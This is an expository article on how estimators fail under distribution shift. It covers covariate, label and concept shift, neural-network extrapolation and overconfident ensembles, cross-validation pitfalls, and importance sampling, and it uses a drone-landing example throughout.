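# Estimator failure under distribution shift, importance sampling, and safe-region estimation in robot learning

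## Estimators, training data and distribution shift

An estimator is a rule that turns data into an estimate of an unknown quantity. The quantity may be a single number, such as the average height of adults in a country, or a function, such as the relation between a drug's dose and its effect. The data used to fit an estimator often arise differently from the new cases it is applied to, a mismatch that statisticians call distribution shift. This happens, for example, when a hospital uses in winter a model it fitted in summer, or when a robot enters states it has never visited. Most textbook theory is built on the assumption that there is no shift. When there is, the practical question is how much one can still learn about the new cases from the old data.

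### Bias, variance and mean squared error

Take an engineer who wants to know the average upward push of the air on a small drone just above the ground. The true figure, which she does not know, is 2 newtons, and single readings scatter around it with a variance of 16 (a standard deviation of 4 newtons). Her estimator is the plain average of four readings. If she repeated the exercise many times, her averages would centre on 2. The bias of an estimator is the difference between that centre and the truth, here zero. The averages would still differ among themselves, and their variance, the mean squared distance from their own centre, would be 16/4 = 4. The mean squared error (MSE) measures the squared distance from the truth instead, and it splits exactly into two parts:

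MSE = bias² + variance

For the plain average this gives 0 + 4 = 4. Suppose the engineer now halves every average before she reports it. Her estimates centre on 1, so the bias is −1, but the variance falls to a quarter of what it was, and the mean squared error is 1 + 1 = 2. The halved average has the lower error only because she has few readings and the true push is small. With sixteen readings, the plain average has a mean squared error of 1 and the halved one has 1.25, since more data reduce the variance but not the bias. With four readings and a true push of 10 newtons, the halved average would have a mean squared error of 26.

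Collecting more data under the same conditions does not remove the bias caused by distribution shift. If an engineer wants to estimate the push in wind but takes all her readings in still air, thousands more of those readings may just make her more confident in the wrong number.

When the unknown is a function, such as the push at every height and speed, its estimator has a separate bias, variance and mean squared error at each input. People usually summarise these by averaging the error over inputs, so the result depends on which inputs are included and how often each occurs.

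### Source, target and three kinds of shift

Here x denotes the inputs and y the output. The available data come from the source distribution, p_s, and the estimate or model will be used on the target distribution, p_t. Standard supervised learning picks the predictor with the smallest average loss on the source data. *Rethinking Importance Weighting for Transfer Learning* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) explains why this works when the two distributions are the same. For any fixed predictor, the average training loss is then an unbiased estimate of the expected loss on the target distribution, and the chosen predictor approaches the best one as the data grow. This guarantee no longer holds when the distributions differ. The paper gives the example of a self-driving car trained in good weather that must also drive in bad weather.

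How the distributions differ matters as much as whether they differ. Any joint distribution of x and y factors as p(x)p(y|x) or as p(y)p(x|y), and the common kinds of shift change one factor in one of these products while the other factor stays fixed.

**Covariate shift** is a change in the distribution of inputs, p_s(x) ≠ p_t(x), while p(y|x) stays the same. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and used at night, when brightness and contrast are different but what counts as a pedestrian is the same. *Minimum Wasserstein distance estimator under covariate shift* (Lang, Zhang and Liu, 2026) describes a less obvious example. Laboratories choose which compounds to screen by their molecular characteristics, so the screened compounds differ systematically from the wider chemical space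 in which a new drug might lie.

**Label shift** is a change in the distribution of outputs, p_s(y) ≠ p_t(y), while p(x|y) stays the same. In *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018) imagine a classifier trained in August to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays, using data in which 0.1% of patients have the disease. In January it flags 5% of patients. Pneumonia still looks the same on an X-ray, but far more people have it. They suspect that the true rate is above 5%, because a classifier trained when the disease was rare will tend to predict "healthy" in doubtful cases. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) lists the ordinary causes of such shifts: seasons, public health measures, and changes in the population and in clinical practice.

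**A changed relation between x and y**, which many authors call concept shift, means that the same input now goes with a different output. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) gives an example. Before 2020 a radiologist might have labelled certain patchy shadows on a chest X-ray as bacterial pneumonia, but afterwards might label the same shadows as COVID-19. Weighting some of the old labels more heavily than others does not help, because the labels for those images are out of date.

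Not all papers use these terms as defined above. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (Kimura and Hino, 2024) calls label shift "target shift", where "target" means the output y, not the target distribution. Definitions of concept shift also vary. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* restricts the term, when x causes y, to cases where p(x) stays fixed, whereas *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) uses it whenever p(y|x) changes. The second definition also covers most label shift.

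Lipton and colleagues illustrate that last point with a classifier whose only input is whether the patient coughs. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 80% of pneumonia patients and 10% of everyone else cough. If 0.1% of patients have pneumonia, a coughing patient has it with a probability of about 0.8%. If 5% of patients have it, the probability is about 30%. The coughing rates in the two groups have not changed, but p(y|x) has risen almost fortyfold. A hospital that mistook this for covariate shift would keep the old p(y|x) and greatly underestimate how likely coughing patients are to have pneumonia.

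The inputs alone also don't determine which kind of shift has occurred. When the fixed classifier goes from 0.1% to 5% positives, Lipton and colleagues can infer that p(x) has changed, but covariate shift and label shift would both change it. They say the problem is impossible without some assumption about what the two distributions have in common. Causal knowledge often supplies that assumption. They cite earlier work that links covariate shift to predicting effects from causes, and label shift to predicting causes from effects, as when a doctor infers a disease from its symptoms. A robot's state and motor commands cause its next motion, so most robot learning problems fall under covariate shift.

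### The density ratio and overlap

Under covariate shift a single function describes the whole difference between source and target. Since p(y|x) is common to both, it cancels when one divides the joint distributions:

p_t(x, y) / p_s(x, y) = p_t(x) / p_s(x) = w(x)

The density ratio w(x) is above 1 for inputs more common in the target than in the source, and below 1 for inputs less common in the target.

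Suppose an engineer has a log of 100 landings, 90 at half a metre per second and 10 at one metre per second, but the drone will land at each speed half the time in future. The ratio is 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56, for the slower landings and 0.5/0.1 = 5 for the faster ones. If the air pushes with an average of 1 newton at the lower speed and 3 newtons at the higher, the plain average of the log is 1.2 newtons. The future average is 2 newtons, which the engineer gets exactly if she multiplies each recorded force by its ratio before averaging.

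If the plan includes landings at two metres per second and the log has none, the source density there is zero. The ratio would require division by zero, and there would be no records to weight. The overlap condition rules this out by requiring p_s(x) > 0 wherever p_t(x) > 0. In other words, the support of the target (the region in which it can produce inputs) must lie inside the support of the source. The source may cover more than the target, so the log can also contain landings at speeds nobody intends to use again. For label shift, Lipton and colleagues require the same of the outputs, so a classifier's training data must contain examples of every class that will appear later.

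Overlap between distributions doesn't guarantee that an engineer's samples include the relevant cases. If a landing at two metres per second had a one-in-a-million chance in the old regime, the overlap condition holds, but the log will probably contain no such landings, just as if they had been impossible.

### An average over the target, or a value at one point

The drone example simplifies a problem in *Robust Regression for Safe Exploration in Control* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2019). Near the ground, airflow from a drone's own rotors disturbs its motion in ways that the standard physical model captures poorly. Liu and colleagues therefore use flight data to learn the missing force, y, from the drone's height and velocity, x. Repeated slow landings provide plenty of data, but to land fast the drone must pass through combinations of height and speed that it has never recorded, and it must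 not crash while gathering the new data. Liu and colleagues classify this as covariate shift, because the "underlying true physics stay constant" while the states change. *Chance-Constrained Trajectory Optimization for Safe Exploration and Learning of Nonlinear Systems* (2020) also treats each step of a robot's exploration as covariate shift, with the motor command as part of the input.

The same physical law governs slow and fast landings, but whether data on one can be used to learn about the other depends on what the engineer wants to know.

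She may want an average over the target distribution, such as the mean force over next month's landings or the mean error of her model on them. If next month's speeds all occur in the log, she can recover the average by reweighting, without assuming anything about the shape of the function that links speed to force. She does need covariate shift, overlap, a decent knowledge of w(x), and weights moderate enough that the estimate does not depend mostly on a handful of records. Lang and colleagues work in this setting, with inputs and outputs from the source, only inputs from the target, and a target average to estimate. They point out that several older problems have the same form, including estimating a population mean when some people's answers are missing.

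Or she may want the force at two metres per second, a speed the drone has never reached in landing. Reweighting slow landings cannot provide this. Pfister and Bühlmann (2024), in *Extrapolation-Aware Nonparametric Statistical Inference*, use the word extrapolation only for this situation, inference about a conditional function at an input outside the support of the data. They note that without further assumptions, the distribution of the data does not determine the function's value there. Even infinitely many slow landings would therefore not be enough. *Discrete Choice Analysis with Machine Learning Capabilities* (2021) makes the same point with prices. If a shop has only ever charged between five and ten pounds, two demand curves that agree over that range but differ at fifteen pounds have the same training loss, so choosing between them requires assumptions or information from outside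 the data.

Pfister and Bühlmann sort the assumptions used to extrapolate beyond the data into three groups. One can assume a parametric form for the whole function, such as force being linear in speed, assume that a property such as smoothness or a steady rise carries over from the observed region, or rely on a mechanism such as the equations of aerodynamics. Their own proposal is of the second kind. It assumes that the function's slope outside the data stays within the range of slopes found inside the data. Suppose the force in the log rises by between 2 and 5 newtons for each extra metre per second, and is 3 newtons at one metre per second, the fastest speed recorded. Then the force lies between 5 and 8 newtons at two metres per second, and between 7 and 13 at three. The range widens with distance from the data, as it should. But if the air begins to behave differently at some speed above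 the recorded ones, the assumption is false, the true force may lie outside the range, and the log cannot be used to detect this.

Structural assumptions can give much more than a range. In *Distributional Extrapolation for Interactions*, Šola, Shen and Bühlmann (2026) describe the behaviour of modern models outside the support of their training data as "often unstable and poorly understood", and show a case where theory permits extrapolation. From data on drugs given one at a time, they can determine the effect of combinations within the range of doses tested for each drug. This requires the response to be a sum of separate effects and interaction terms of a particular form. The random noise must also enter inside the interaction terms, and the interaction part must strictly increase or strictly decrease as the noise grows. These are strong conditions, and Šola and colleagues acknowledge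 that the neural networks they use to implement the method do not enforce all of them. The drone's records have a similar gap if it has flown fast at altitude but only slowly near the ground, since they cover each speed and each height but not fast flight near the ground.

In practice, the data often cover only part of a target. Suppose a fifth of next month's landings will be at two metres per second and the rest will split evenly between the two recorded speeds. The mean force is then 0.8 × 2 newtons plus 0.2 times the unknown force at two metres per second. Under the assumption about steepness, the mean is between 2.6 and 3.2 newtons. Without that assumption, the data put no limits on the mean, even though they cover four fifths of the landings.

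*General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (Chen and Xia, 2026) shows that a standard definition of concept shift breaks down where the source distribution has no support, and replaces it with one that compares outputs at nearby source and target inputs instead of at identical ones. Where there is no support, any relation between x and y is compatible with the source distribution, so one cannot measure whether the relation has changed between source and target. The engineer's log therefore cannot confirm that fast landings follow the same law as slow ones, and she has to take that claim from physics.

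For a robot, the error in a single state usually matters more than the average error, because one large error can cause a crash even when the mean error over the whole landing is small. Liu and colleagues therefore prove separate guarantees for the mean error over the target distribution and the worst error near the data. The guarantee on the worst error requires a limit on how fast the force can change from one state to the next.

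The engineer first has to recognise that the planned states lie away from the recorded ones, because a fitted model returns a prediction for both. Where source and target overlap, she can weight the old records. She should then check that the overlap is real and that a few landings do not carry most of the weight before deciding whether to train a model with those weights. For states beyond the records, she needs a bound on the error and the assumption it depends on. Finally, she has to look for failures inside any proposed safe set of speeds and heights before anyone trusts it.

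## Why estimates fail away from the training data

A model that fits its training data well can fail elsewhere for three reasons. First, the model may be too simple to represent the true relationship, so an error that is small near the data grows farther away. Second, noise in a finite sample makes the model's parameters slightly wrong, and the effect of this also grows with distance from the data. Third, the data may contain no information about a region, so several possible relationships would fit them equally well. Collecting more data of the same kind reduces only the error caused by noise.

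### A straight line fitted to a curve

Suppose the true relation is y = x², the inputs are uniform on [0, 1], and an engineer fits a straight line by least squares. Her model is misspecified, meaning no line equals the true function. On this interval, the covariance of x and x² and the variance of x are both 1/12, so the best slope is 1. The best line passes through the point of averages, (1/2, 1/3), so with unlimited data she would get y = x − 1/6.

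Between 0 and 1, the line y = x − 1/6 differs from the curve y = x² by at most 0.167, with a root-mean-square error of 0.075. At x = 2, the line gives 1.83 but the true value is 4, so the error is 2.17. The difference between the curve and the line is x² − x + 1/6, and the squared term soon dominates outside the interval. Giving more weight to the points near x = 1 when fitting the line would reduce the error at x = 2, but no straight line can match the curve everywhere.

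Real samples are finite and noisy. If each reading of y carries noise of variance s² and the engineer has n readings, the noise gives her fitted line at x a variance of about

(s²/n) × (1 + 12(x − 1/2)²)

The 1 in the bracket comes from uncertainty about the height of the line at the centre of the data. The other term comes from uncertainty about its slope, which matters more the farther x is from the centre. (The random positions of the inputs add a further term when the line is misspecified, but that also shrinks in proportion to 1/n.)

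| Input x | True value | Best line | Size of error | Variance from noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.333 | 0.083 | s²/n |
| 1 | 1 | 0.833 | 0.167 | 4s²/n |
| 2 | 4 | 1.833 | 2.167 | 28s²/n |
| 3 | 9 | 2.833 | 6.167 | 76s²/n |

Statisticians call the factor that multiplies s² the leverage of the input. For a fitted line, the leverages of the n training points add up to 2, the number of fitted parameters, so their average is 2/n. An input at x = 2 has a leverage of 28/n, fourteen times that average. Because leverage depends only on the inputs, the engineer can use it to identify high variance at a new point before she takes any readings there, but she can't use it to identify bias.

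If the noise variance is 1, the line's variance at x = 2 is about 2.8 with 10 readings and 0.028 with 1,000. The squared bias is 4.69 in both cases. With 10 readings, an interval of two standard deviations either side of the line runs from about −1.5 to 5.2, which includes the true value of 4. With 1,000 readings, the interval runs from 1.5 to 2.2 and no longer includes the true value.

If the engineer adds an x² term, her model can match the truth exactly and the bias disappears. The quadratic's variance is only 2.25s²/n at x = 0.5, but at x = 2 it is 873s²/n, compared with 28s²/n for the straight line. With a noise variance of 1, the quadratic has a larger mean squared error at x = 2 than the straight line until she has about 180 readings.

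### When the data are silent

The quadratic is the right model only if y = x² also holds beyond 1. Suppose the true curve follows x² up to x = 1 and then stays at 1. The readings on [0, 1] would be the same, and the quadratic would still fit them perfectly, but at x = 2 it would predict 4 when the true value is 1. We could tell from a large sample that the straight line fits poorly, because it is too high in the middle of the interval and too low at both ends, but we could not tell from any sample on [0, 1] that the quadratic is wrong beyond 1.

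*Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* (2026) illustrates the same problem as the two demand curves described earlier, using the sine function and the polynomial made of the first five terms of its Taylor series. Between −π and π the two are less than 0.01 apart, but at 2π the sine is 0 and the polynomial is about 11.9. The paper also shows how assuming that a process repeats can make up for missing data. If a network receives sin x and cos x as inputs instead of x, every new x falls on the same circle as the training data and the network no longer has to extrapolate, though this helps only if the true process does repeat.

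### How common models extrapolate

Where the data do not determine the answer, the form of the model does, and common models behave very differently.

A cubic fitted to the engineer's data would also have no bias, but its variance at x = 2 would be about 28,700s²/n, over thirty times that of the quadratic. *Interpretable neural network system identification method for two families of second-order systems* (2025), which describes a method for learning equations of motion from data, reports that a polynomial can extrapolate reliably if the true system contains the same terms. For more complicated systems, polynomials often give very large or physically impossible values outside the fitted range.

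Nearest-neighbour methods predict the average output of the closest training points. Beyond x = 1 the closest points are always the same ones, so the prediction stays at about 1 whether x is 2, 3 or 100. Random forests, which average the training outputs in small cells of the input space, also predict a constant there. At x = 2 both methods are wrong by about 3, which is worse than the straight line.

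Many neural networks consist of ReLU units, which output zero for negative signals and pass positive ones through unchanged. With one input, such a network's output is a chain of straight segments, and it continues in a straight line beyond the last joint. In *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) proved that the slope of a very wide two-layer network settles to a constant along any direction from the origin, with an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/distance. They also trained networks of various depths and widths, and found that straight lines fitted to the predictions outside the training range always explained more than 99% of the variation. The networks thus became almost linear as soon as they left the data. They failed to extrapolate quadratic, cosine and square-root functions.

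Linear functions were an exception only when the training inputs covered every direction from the origin. If an input variable was always negative or never changed, the networks could extrapolate even a linear function badly. A landing log has this fault because it contains only downward speeds.

Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, trained networks with different kinds of unit on y = x² between −3 and 3, using one hidden layer of 64 units. All fitted the training range almost exactly. Beyond x = 3, a ReLU network that keeps the curve's slope there follows roughly 6x − 9, which gives 27 at x = 6 instead of 36. A network of sigmoid units, whose outputs are bounded, levelled off near 20 on one side and 23 on the other. GELU units, a smooth relative of ReLU common in language models, are flat on one side and rising on the other. The GELU network contained units facing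 each way, so its predictions kept growing in both directions, but too slowly. It predicted about 1,100 at x = 200 and 1,180 at x = −200, where the true value is 40,000. Across five widths with three random starts each, the predictions of 14 of 15 GELU networks kept growing in both directions.

Rocha and colleagues also separate two conditions for successful extrapolation. The network must be able to represent the true function, and the training data must be sufficient to identify it. A ReLU network can learn |x| from an interval around zero and extrapolate it with almost no error. It could also represent a sawtooth with fifty teeth, but it would not learn the other forty-seven from training data that covers only three.

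Some networks' predictions approach a constant, rather than diverging, as the inputs shift further from the training data. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) observed this in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, which studied networks with high-dimensional inputs such as images and text, using eight datasets and three loss functions. They measured each shift by how well a small classifier could tell the new data from the training data. The constant is the prediction that minimises the average training loss when the model ignores its input. For squared error, it is the average training output.

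Kang and colleagues' explanation is that the layers of a trained network respond mainly to a few directions in which the training examples lie. An unfamiliar input has less of its signal in those directions, so the signal shrinks from layer to layer until the output is dominated by the network's fixed terms, which together come close to the best constant. The researchers found exceptions, including adversarial inputs (inputs altered to fool the network), and acknowledge that they cannot yet say exactly when outputs will drift toward the constant.

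Whether the drift is safe depends on the constant. In one test, a model earned 1 point for naming an image correctly, lost 4 for a mistake and got 0 for abstaining. The best constant estimate was −3.5 for naming any class and 0 for abstaining, so a network trained to predict the points abstained more often as the images became noisier. Drift of this kind might be less safe in a drone that predicted the air's push from camera images, because its estimate in unfamiliar conditions would approach the average of its log (1.2 newtons in the earlier example), however hard the air really pushed.

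Rocha and colleagues explain the two patterns by the type of network. Their networks with diverging predictions had few inputs, unbounded outputs and no normalisation layers (which rescale the signals inside a network). Bounded outputs, normalisation and high-dimensional inputs all make constant predictions more likely. They consider constant predictions more dangerous in some respects, because a plausible middling value arouses less suspicion than an absurd one.

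When a network's predictions level off outside the training data, they may not settle at a cautious average. *Why Can't Neural Networks Master Extrapolation?* (Dakhmouche and Gorji, 2025) proves that networks of sigmoid or tanh units with a single input approach constants exponentially fast beyond the training interval, and that these constants depend on the fitted weights. The paper's standard sigmoid network had a mean squared extrapolation error of 1.172 on a sine function, whereas always predicting zero for an ordinary sine wave would give an error of at most 1. Combining subnetworks of different depths reduced the error on the sine function to 0.082 but raised it on the tanh function from 0.0018 to 0.0076.

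### Why reported uncertainty can fail as well

The engineer's interval from 1.5 to 2.2 missed the truth because its formula accounts only for variance. Neural networks have no equally simple formula, so practitioners often train an ensemble, a set of networks with the same architecture but different random starting weights. They use the average of the networks' predictions as the estimate and the spread as its uncertainty. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026), a study of networks that stand in for engineering simulations, points out that this calculation never compares a new input with the training inputs. The spread widens in an unfamiliar region only if the networks' predictions happen to diverge there.

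The members of an ensemble may not disagree much even where their estimates are wrong. Rocha and colleagues trained an ensemble of ReLU networks on a function that falls with the square of the distance from the origin, then tested it at distances outside the training range. The error was 2.42, but the disagreement between members was only 9% of the error. Every network continued in a straight line in the same direction, so their agreement was not evidence that they were right.

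A shared error can also arise without such a large shift. *Uncertainty Quantification for AI-Driven Crash Simulation Surrogates* (2026) used ten networks to predict how a car's bumper beam deforms. Nine of them had errors between 2.45% and 2.50% on held-out simulations. In one of those simulations, the networks agreed so closely, and shared so much bias, that a band of two standard deviations either side of their mean contained the true value only 5% of the time. With well-estimated, normally distributed errors, the figure would be about 95%.

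In *Comparative study of ensemble-based uncertainty quantification methods for neural network interatomic potentials*, Kurniawan, Wen and colleagues (2025) tracked how uncertainty estimates changed as inputs moved steadily away from the training data. Their networks predict the energy of carbon structures from the positions of the atoms. They built four ensembles of 100 models each, one by resampling the data, one by changing the starting weights, one by switching off random units and one by saving copies during training. On held-out structures like those in the training set, average errors and average uncertainties were similar in size. Kurniawan and colleagues then stretched and compressed diamond, graphite and graphene in small steps and compared the predictions with quantum-mechanical calculations.

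For diamond, most of the reference values fell outside the uncertainty band. As the distortion increased, the uncertainty of all four ensembles at first rose more slowly than the error, then often levelled off or fell while the error kept growing. A graph neural network, which has a different architecture, was also overconfident. Kurniawan and colleagues suspected that their tanh units were saturating far from the data, so that all the models gave similar outputs. But the units were also saturated near the undistorted structure, so saturation alone does not explain why the uncertainty fell.

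Ensembles are still among the better options. The review *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) finds that they beat approximate Bayesian methods on accuracy, calibration and detecting unfamiliar inputs in several independent benchmarks, though their lead narrows once the individual networks are well calibrated. Wide disagreement among the networks is therefore a reason to distrust a prediction, but close agreement is only weak evidence that the prediction is right when the input is far from the training data.

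An engineer who knows little about the function could sensibly use distance from the training data as the alarm instead, but distance does not measure error. Rocha and colleagues trained models on sin(x² + y²) at distances between 1 and 2.2 from the origin and tested them at distances up to 4. Because the sine repeats, the training data already determined the answers at 56.3% of the test points for anyone who knew the formula. A search over possible formulas found the right one and predicted those points almost perfectly, even though they were farther from the training data on average than the other test points. The search succeeded because its building blocks included the sine. When the researchers removed the sine, the search returned a wrong formula with a visibly poor fit, and the program gave no warning.

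### Why ordinary cross-validation hides the problem

Cross-validation is the usual way to estimate a model's error on new data. The engineer divides her data at random into several parts, trains on all but one, tests on the remaining one, and repeats this until she has tested on every part. Every test point therefore comes from the same distribution as the training points and usually has close neighbours among them. With plenty of noiseless data on x², cross-validation estimates the straight line's root-mean-square error as 0.075. This estimate is correct for new inputs between 0 and 1, but it doesn't reflect the line's error of 2.17 at x = 2.

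Suppose she instead withholds the whole upper half and trains only on inputs below 0.5. The best line is then x/2 − 1/24, and its root-mean-square error on the upper half is 0.29, almost four times the earlier figure. Withholding the lower half gives the same error. The test shows that the line fails to extrapolate, but it still understates the error at x = 2, which is farther from the training data than the withheld half was.

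Differences of this size occur in practice. *Moving beyond spatial and random cross-validation in environmental modelling* (Linnenbrink, Nowosad and Meyer, 2026) cites earlier results on global maps built from clustered field samples. With random splits, a map of soil worms (nematodes) had an R² of 0.46, meaning its predictions accounted for 46% of the variation in the outputs. When whole areas were withheld instead, R² fell to 0.19. For a map of a leaf property, it fell from 0.62 to 0.30. In simulations where the true error was known, *Assessing the performance of spatial cross-validation approaches* (2023) likewise found that random splits gave error estimates that were too low. The most accurate estimates came from withholding groups of neighbouring points and discarding a buffer of points around them.

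The region to withhold need not be geographical. For the discovery of new materials, *Big-Data Science in Porous Materials* (2020) describes sorting known materials into clusters with similar properties and leaving out one cluster at a time. *Quantifying Out-of-Training Uncertainty of Neural-Network based Turbulence Closures* (2025) divided the inputs of a fluid model in two, trained on one half and tested on the other. The error of every method rose sharply at the boundary. When the training data came from the negative half, the largest error was not at the point farthest from the data. An exact Gaussian process, a model that gives a mean and a standard deviation at every input, had the lowest error. A deep ensemble had the second-lowest error but was overconfident at the edge of its training data, which a robot would reach before any other unfamiliar region.

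Consecutive readings in a robot log are nearly identical. A random split puts readings from the same landing into both the training and the test set, so the test partly measures how well the model fits landings it was trained on. Withholding whole landings from training removes this flaw, and withholding all landings above a certain speed tests extrapolation to landings faster than any in the training set.

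Withholding regions can also be too severe a test. If the samples are spread at random over the area where the model will be used, the model has to extrapolate little, so block-wise tests greatly overstate its error. Linnenbrink and colleagues confirm this in simulations and recommend choosing splits so that test points are about as far from the training data as the places where the model will make predictions.

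A hold-out test cannot measure a model's error outside the range of the full data set. *Approaches for enhancing extrapolability in process-based and data-driven models in hydrology* (2024) notes this limit for tests that leave out one measuring site or one year at a time. If the true curve flattens at x = 1, the quadratic would pass every hold-out test on [0, 1] and still be wrong by 3 at x = 2.

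### The objection from high dimensions

Many people use "extrapolation" to mean prediction outside the convex hull of the training data, which is the smallest region without dents or holes that contains all the data points. In one dimension, the hull is the interval from the lowest to the highest value. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021) argue in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* that almost every prediction by a modern model is an extrapolation in this sense, so the term cannot distinguish the predictions that go wrong.

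Balestriero and colleagues rely on a theorem about points drawn uniformly from a ball in d dimensions. As d grows, a new point almost certainly falls outside the dataset's convex hull unless the dataset has more than about 2^(d/2)/d points, which is about 11 trillion for 100 dimensions. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) explains this intuitively: nearly all the volume of a high-dimensional object lies near its surface, so each new point is likely to lie beyond the existing points in some direction. Balestriero and colleagues then checked real images, using the internal features of a trained network. With 10 randomly chosen features, at least 90% of the test images in three standard datasets lay inside the hull of the training images. With 30 features, the shares fell to 14%, 0% and 1%.

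In *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, Bonnasse-Gahot (2022) replied that the features have far fewer degrees of freedom than there are features. He compressed the 128 features of several image classifiers to eight or even four numbers and lost almost no accuracy. In this smaller space, most test images lay inside the hull. The compression is open to dispute, since Balestriero and colleagues show that common methods for reducing dimensions can make points appear inside a hull when they are not. But Bonnasse-Gahot also found that closeness to the training data predicted accuracy better than hull membership did, which weakens the hull definition whoever is right about the compression.

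The objection is correct that a point outside the hull of a high-dimensional dataset is no cause for alarm by itself, but this does not mean that models work well under distribution shift. Balestriero and colleagues used standard test images, which resemble the training images. These images fall outside the hull of the training sample but are still within the support of the distribution it came from. A model can have a low average error on such points and a very high error on inputs that the distribution never produces.

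Estimates inside the hull can also fail, even with a single input. If the engineer has readings between 0 and 1 and between 3 and 4, then x = 2 is inside the hull, but no reading is closer than one unit to it. Linnenbrink and colleagues argue that large gaps like this deserve the same suspicion as areas outside the hull, and describe interpolation and extrapolation as two ends of a continuum.

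## How importance sampling corrects an average

Where source and target overlap, the engineer can avoid extrapolating by multiplying each recorded force by its density ratio and averaging the results. In the drone example, this corrected the mean from 1.2 newtons to 2. The method is called importance sampling, and the proof that it works takes four lines.

### The identity

Let f(x) be the quantity of interest, μ its average over the target distribution, and S the set of inputs where the source density is positive.

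1. E_t[f(x)] = ∫ f(x) p_t(x) dx
2. = ∫_S f(x) p_t(x) dx
3. = ∫_S f(x) [p_t(x)/p_s(x)] p_s(x) dx
4. = E_s[w(x) f(x)]

The first line is the definition of μ. The second leaves out the inputs outside S, which doesn't change the result because, by overlap, the target never produces them. The third multiplies and divides by p_s(x), which is never zero inside S. The last applies the definition of an average again, this time over the source. The same steps work for noisy outputs y in place of f(x), since under covariate shift p(y|x) is the same in both distributions.

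Overlap is a slightly stronger condition than the proof needs. *Monte Carlo* (Owen, 2018) requires the source density to be positive only where f(x)p_t(x) is not zero. *Monte Carlo Methods* (Kennedy, 2016) uses this weaker condition to estimate the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds 4 by sampling only values above 4. Here f is 1 above 4 and 0 below it, so the omitted region contributes nothing to the average.

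### The plain and the self-normalised estimator

With n samples from the source, the plain estimator replaces the average in line 4 with a sample average:

(1/n) Σ w(x_i) f(x_i)

It is unbiased for every n, because the identity gives each term an expected value of μ.

The self-normalised estimator divides by the sum of the weights instead of by n:

Σ w(x_i) f(x_i) / Σ w(x_i)

Setting f = 1 in the identity shows that the weights average 1 over the source. In a finite sample they average a little more or less, and the self-normalised estimator corrects for that by dividing by their average. This makes it biased, since the expected value of a ratio is not generally the ratio of the expected values. Both it and the plain estimator are consistent, meaning that they approach μ as n grows, because the average of w(x)f(x) approaches μ and the average weight approaches 1.

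Suppose the old flying regime makes 10% of landings at the higher speed, but by chance a log of 100 landings contains 14 of them. Each slow landing has a weight of 0.56 and a force of 1 newton, and each fast landing has a weight of 5 and a force of 3 newtons. The plain estimate is then 2.58 newtons and the self-normalised one is 2.19. If the log contains only six fast landings, the estimates are 1.42 and 1.73. Over many logs of this size, the standard error is 0.43 newtons for the plain estimator and about 0.17 for the self-normalised one.

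The survey *Optimality in importance sampling* (Llorente and Martino, 2025) notes that the self-normalised estimate always lies between the smallest and largest observed values of f, while the plain estimate can fall outside that range. The self-normalised estimate is therefore exact when f is constant. Constant factors in the densities cancel, so it also works when the densities are known only up to such a factor, as is common in Bayesian statistics.

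The self-normalised estimator's bias can be dangerous, however. Thomas and Brunskill (2017), in *Importance Sampling with Unequal Support*, point out that with a single record the weight cancels, so the expected estimate is the source average. More records move it toward the target average, but very slowly if the records that are common under the source are extremely rare under the target. They imagine a new insulin policy that is very different from a patient's current one and much worse. Self-normalised estimates from the old data would cluster near the current policy's good results, and a confidence interval could be narrow and wrong. Thomas and Brunskill therefore want an unbiased estimator for such decisions.

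### The variance and the best source

For independent samples, the variance of the plain estimator is

(1/n) × (E_s[w(x)² f(x)²] − μ²)

One factor of w(x) turns a source average into a target average, so the first term in the bracket also equals E_t[w(x) f(x)²]. The variance is therefore large when inputs with both a large weight and a large f(x) are common under the target distribution.

To find the source with the lowest variance, one can use the fact that an average of squares is never less than the square of the average:

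E_s[w(x)² f(x)²] ≥ (E_s[w(x)|f(x)|])² = (E_t[|f(x)|])²

The right-hand side does not depend on the source. The two sides are equal only when w(x)|f(x)| is constant, so the best source density is proportional to |f(x)| p_t(x).

If f is never negative, every weighted sample from this source equals μ, so the variance is zero and one sample is enough. But turning f(x)p_t(x) into a density requires dividing it by its integral, which is μ, the quantity being estimated. Llorente and Martino add that this source is also hard to sample from. It is still a useful guide, because one can often compute f(x)p_t(x) at any given point and look for a simple distribution of roughly the same shape.

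For the self-normalised estimator, the best source is proportional to |f(x) − μ| p_t(x), which again requires μ. With this source, the estimator's variance for large n is about (E_t[|f(x) − μ|])²/n, so it cannot reach zero unless f is constant.

Neither formula generally gives the target itself as the source. Llorente and Martino used the self-normalised estimator to estimate the mean of a normal target distribution from 500 samples. Drawing directly from the target gave a mean squared error of 0.0020. A normal source with 1.5 times the target's standard deviation reduced the error to 0.0016, while one with five times the target's raised it to 0.0037.

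### Choosing a source, or correcting data that already exist

People use the same formula both to run simulations and to analyze logged data. Someone running a simulation knows the target distribution, can evaluate f anywhere, and chooses the source, called a proposal distribution, to reduce the variance. If it works badly, she can choose another. The engineer with a flight log has to use the distribution that the old flights produced, and she may have to estimate the weights as well. She can use the variance formula to recognize a poor estimate, but not to change the flights she has already logged.

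Importance sampling got its name from the simulation work. *An attempt to trace the birth of importance sampling* (2022) follows the term back to a paper by Kahn and Harris for a 1949 symposium in Los Angeles on Monte Carlo methods (calculation by random sampling). J. H. Curtiss cited their paper in a footnote to an article published elsewhere, and passed on W. Edwards Deming's remark that survey statisticians had known the method for years as sampling "with probability in proportion to size". *Methods of Reducing Sample Size in Monte Carlo Computations* (Kahn and Marshall, 1953) presented importance sampling as one of three general ways to get the same accuracy from fewer samples.

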